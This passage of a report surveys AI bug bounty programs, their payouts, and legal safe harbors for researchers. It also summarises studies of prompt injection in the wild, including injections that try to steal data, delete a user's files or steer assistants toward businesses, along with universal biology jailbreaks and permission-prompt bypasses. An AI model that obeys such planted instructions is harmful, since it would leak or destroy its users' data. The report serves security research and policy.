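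Press reports also disagree about how much Google paid after it opened the AI VRP in October 2025. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. Both put the total for AI flaws that year at $890,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* credits all $890,000 to the AI VRP, which is probably a mistake, since the Tokyo event took place six months before the program opened. If the total includes Tokyo, the other two figures leave only $100,000 to $140,000 for other AI reports that year.

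AI flaws accounted for about 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid through all its programs in 2025. Chrome researchers received over $3.7 million and cloud researchers over $3.5 million, according to SecurityWeek. The distinction between AI flaws and other flaws is unclear, though. In describing the Android program, heise online mentions errors in Gemini that let people bypass the lock screen on Android devices.

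The Tokyo event alone probably accounts for almost half of what Google paid for AI flaws in 2025. Google also held a cloud bugSWAT in Sunnyvale in June 2025, which produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report, more than twice the Tokyo average. The cloud flaws may have been more serious, or Google may just set higher rewards for them.

The growth in payouts from $55,000 in the first year to $890,000 in 2025 is weak evidence of whether Gemini became more or less secure. Google invited skilled researchers to an event and then opened a program with its own rewards. Either step would have raised the total even if the number of flaws had stayed the same.

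Payment totals can also leave out useful work. Embrace The Red reported an image-link flaw in Google Colab, a service for running code in online notebooks, when Colab's assistant couldn't yet read a notebook's contents. Google fixed the flaw but didn't pay for the report. Google later gave the assistant that access, which would have made the flaw serious, so the report may have prevented real thefts.

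The number of reports is an even weaker measure. Google said that one in six of the first year's reports, or about 25, led to key improvements. The count can also grow without a matching increase in real bugs, as in the open-source surge that Keverenge described, and it leaves out the flaws that researchers missed. Estimating how much harm the bounty prevented would require knowing which flaws criminals would otherwise have found and used.

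### What attackers are doing

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, describes a search for evidence of real attacks on the public web. Google staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used Gemini to judge the intent of each passage and checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

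Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. Some website owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work. It found few advanced attacks and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

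Malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the absolute increase could be small. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because hijacked AI systems can now do more for an attacker and attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organized tools.

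Google's search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. The search also couldn't cover private emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, where Rehberger and Nassi's team planted their instructions.

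## Other companies' programs and legal protection for researchers

Like Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pay outsiders for security flaws but exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run separate bounties for defeating a model's safeguards on subjects such as biological weapons.

### Paying for breaches of security

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't qualify as ordinary security vulnerabilities. The program pays when an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information (OpenAI, 2026), which is similar to Google's categories of rogue actions and data exfiltration. The attack has to work at least half the time. That threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes attacks that a criminal would use. An attack that works once in ten tries would still hit 100,000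 people if it reached a million people's assistants.

OpenAI's program pays at most $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, well below Google's $20,000 base reward for a rogue action. But OpenAI can move a report to its Security Bug Bounty, which pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT, so a serious hijacking might earn more. At Google, a single panel handles both security and abuse reports and pays the highest reward that either of its two tables allows, according to SecurityWeek.

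Microsoft's rule is the closest to Google's. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The program offers up to $30,000 for conventional flaws such as code injection, $12,000 for leaked information and $8,000 for what Microsoft calls inference manipulation. People can still report content problems to Microsoft's security staff, without payment, by choosing "AI derived harm" on the usual form. This route seems better for a serious jailbreaker than Google's in-product feedback button.

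Under a policy dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code, and gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a researcher who hijacks Claude with a hidden instruction can't be sure the attack is in scope. Anthropic also says it is working on a broader fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and will probably close reports of them as duplicates in the meantime.

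Microsoft likewise excludes types of flaw for which it is investigating broad defenses. These exclusions resemble Google's refusal to pay for issues it already knows about, and they could last for years for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* are inconsistent about flaws the company already knows about. The eligibility criteria exclude them, but under the FAQ, the first outside report of an unfixed flaw can still earn a reward.

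### Paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications on 23 April 2026. Researchers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI later doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and limited the program to GPT-5.6 after 27 July.

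This design avoids most of the difficulties behind Google's exclusion of jailbreaks. OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so no panel has to decide how dangerous each new answer is. Only the first universal jailbreak earns the full reward, which keeps the cost predictable even if people can reword a prompt forever. The drawback is that outsiders can't learn from the results unless OpenAI publishes them, because OpenAI vets the participants and a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, output and finding.

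Anthropic has offered similar rewards. After an invitation-only program for model safety issues, it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it raised the maximum to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. Both offers covered systems that Anthropic hadn't yet released, which gave it a chance to fix them before release.

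For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, though it hasn't announced a reward. It has drafted a scale for rating them, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
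- How easily could an attacker discover it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further," the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

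Google's panel could use the same comparison to decide whether a dangerous answer was already available elsewhere. But the scale is only a draft for one subject, and people still have to judge each score. It would also need changes before Anthropic could base payments on it, because a trusted researcher who kept a technique confidential would lower its discoverability score and so earn less.

Huntr pays for prompt attacks through contests. It used to pay for reports of flaws in open-source AI software, but stopped taking them on 30 June 2026, largely to spare the software's maintainers the work of checking them. In Huntr's *Inside Job* contest, which ended in September, people typed prompts by hand to make three test agents reveal secrets or the names of internal tools. Huntr's system can detect a win automatically, which makes triage easy, but beating a test agent doesn't fix a product that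 people use.

Huntr also offers up to $3,000 for flaws in the files that store AI models, such as one that lets a file run an attacker's code when someone opens it. Huntr's *Participation Terms* bar minors and residents of Italy from taking part, and prohibit anyone from disclosing a submission to a third party.

The date beside each program in the table is that of the terms or announcement.

| Program | What it covers | Pays for jailbreaks? | Top reward | Who may take part | Limits on publication |
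|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI VRP (October 2025) | Harm to other users; theft of protected assets such as model weights | No | $30,000 | The public, outside sanctioned territories and Russia | Reasonable notice to Google |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents; leaks of proprietary information; evasion of account controls | No | $7,500 | The public, by application | No rule in the announcement |
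| OpenAI Bio Bounty (April to July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Yes | $50,000 | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic public bounty (May 2026) | Infrastructure and code | No | No figure in the policy | The public, outside sanctioned countries | Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty (April 2026; general terms November 2026) | Security flaws in consumer Copilot products | No | $30,000 | Anyone aged 14 or over, outside sanctioned countries | Secret until fixed; attack details for 30 days more |
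| Huntr model files (2026) | Flaws in files that store AI models | No | $3,000 | Adults outside Italy | No disclosure to third parties |
| Huntr Inside Job (September 2026) | Prompt attacks on test agents | Yes | $15,000, shared among winners | Adults outside Italy | No disclosure to third parties |

### Permission, payment and a reply

A safe harbor gives researchers permission to test a system by promising not to sue, report or ban them if they act in good faith and within stated rules. It doesn't require the company to pay researchers or respond to their reports, and a company that pays rewards can still keep its right to sue. Someone who studies jailbreaks may not need the money, but still needs to know that the company won't close their account.

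Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and to acknowledge reports within three business days. Microsoft promises not to sue or call the police over good-faith violations of its bounty rules, and treats research within those rules as authorized under US computer law. It makes no binding promise about response times. Each company reserves the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Huntr's terms contain no safe harbor and require researchers to pay the legal costs of its owner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, in several kinds of dispute.

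Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies can still deter honest research if they alone judge whether it was done in good faith. They compared the policies of seven AI companies and discussed the problem informally with colleagues who test AI systems. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

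The paper acknowledges that its sample left out people who had avoided such research for fear of the consequences, so it shows that suspensions happen but not how many people that fear deters. It reports no suspensions by Google, but most independent testing at the time was of Meta's and OpenAI's models, so perhaps few people had tested Gemini hard enough to provoke one.

Google met three of their eight criteria. It offered programmers public access to Gemini, ran a bug bounty, and gave users some justification when it enforced its rules. They found no safe harbor, special access for researchers, or appeals process. OpenAI met six criteria and partly met the one for a safe harbor.

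Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under its terms of service or under two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical locks.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended wrongly. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run an open appeals process.

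Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both commitments would cover any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. They wouldn't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and in some countries just generating certain kinds of image is a crime.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged US policymakers to support legal protection for AI researchers. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but hasn't done the same for AI safety research.

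### What Google's terms protect

Google's general bounty rules of February 2025 contain no promise not to sue researchers, but they imply some permission to test. Google states that it can't authorize tests of its vendors' websites or its cloud customers' applications, which suggests that it authorizes tests of the services it lists as in scope. A researcher could use this implied permission in court, but it is weaker than Microsoft's explicit statement.

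Google also requires that testing "must not violate any law," which does little to reassure a researcher who worries that the test itself might count as unauthorized access. Google advises people to test from a separate account because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account it disables.

Researchers who study jailbreaks have even less protection. The general rules cover technical vulnerabilities, so the permission they imply probably doesn't extend to content issues, and Longpre and colleagues found that Google's terms of service prohibited jailbreaking. Researchers who follow Google's advice to use in-product feedback may therefore be giving the company evidence that they violated its terms, with no assurance about how it will respond.

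Google could protect people who test for jailbreaks responsibly by promising not to sue or ban them, even if it keeps jailbreaks out of the bounty.

### Misuse and too many reports

Companies reasonably worry about promising researchers legal protection, because a researcher and an attacker may type the same prompt. Anthropic has this problem with Fable 5, and it blocks most requests for help with hacking, even for bug bounties, until it can better restrict that help to people it knows are legitimate.

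Longpre and colleagues replied that criminals would gain no protection, because companies would judge a researcher's conduct afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits, since a company can wait for the evidence before it sues, but less so for account bans. If a company leaves an account open while someone extracts instructions for a weapon, it can't take the instructions back. Advance approval would reduce that risk, but it would favor people at universities over independent hackers, who find many of the flaws.

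The other worry is the volume of reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project cURL, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after complaining about worthless AI-generated reports, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. GitHub told researchers in *Raising the bar* that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. Microsoft's terms of November 2026 allow it to suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked. The volume of reports is a good reason to limit payments or promise slower replies, but a poor reason to withhold permission to test, because a promise not to sue researchers doesn't oblige a company to read their reports.

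### A standard promise for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized, promises not to take legal action, waives some restrictions in its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else pursues them over authorized work.

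HackerOne wrote its framework for good-faith AI research partly because the law was unclear. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing charges over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers, for instance, might not count as security research.

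The framework is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This is a serious limit for AI agents, which increasingly work inside other companies' software. OpenAI tells researchers who test connections to another company's software to obey that company's terms. Microsoft offers more protection. Before it shares details of a report that affects another company, it requires that company to promise in writing not to take legal action against the researcher.

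Contracted work is another way for researchers to report issues that bounties exclude. OpenAI, for example, gives red-team assignments to outside experts it has vetted, though CyberScoop noted that some of them may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

### Was Google first, and did others follow?

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the October 2023 expansion the first bug bounty specific to generative AI. But Crouse (2023) wrote in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities* that Google was joining OpenAI and Microsoft.

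The launch dates support Crouse. OpenAI launched its bounty, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, on 11 April 2023, the same day SiliconANGLE (2023) reported it. In August, the security company Protect AI relaunched Huntr as what it called the world's first bounty platform for AI and machine learning. Microsoft launched a program for its Bing chatbot on 12 October, and Google published its criteria two weeks later, on 26 October.

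OpenAI's program alone doesn't settle whether Pichai's claim is correct, because it paid for security flaws around the model and directed reports of model safety issues to a separate form. Microsoft's program is stronger evidence against the claim. It paid people who used prompts to extract confidential information from Bing's chatbot or to get around limits on its behavior, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. That is a bounty specific to generative AI in the ordinary sense. Pichai's claim might hold for something narrower, such as Google's detailed criteria for each type of AI attack.

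There is also little evidence that other companies copied Google. OpenAI's 2026 categories look a lot like Google's, but OpenAI doesn't credit Google in its announcement, and neither does Anthropic in its policy or Microsoft on its bounty page. All these companies sell assistants that read untrusted text, so they could easily have written similar rules independently.

In some cases, the timing suggests that other companies were not following Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI already excluded model safety issues from its bounty in April 2023 because investigating them takes so much specialist research. Google published a similar exclusion six months later. Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from its reward table on 16 September 2025, three weeks before the AI VRP opened, citing its own severity classification.

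Academics provide the clearest case of outside influence on these programs. After reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic research on model safety. An industry coalition took over Google's SAIF risk map, but the map isn't a set of bounty rules.
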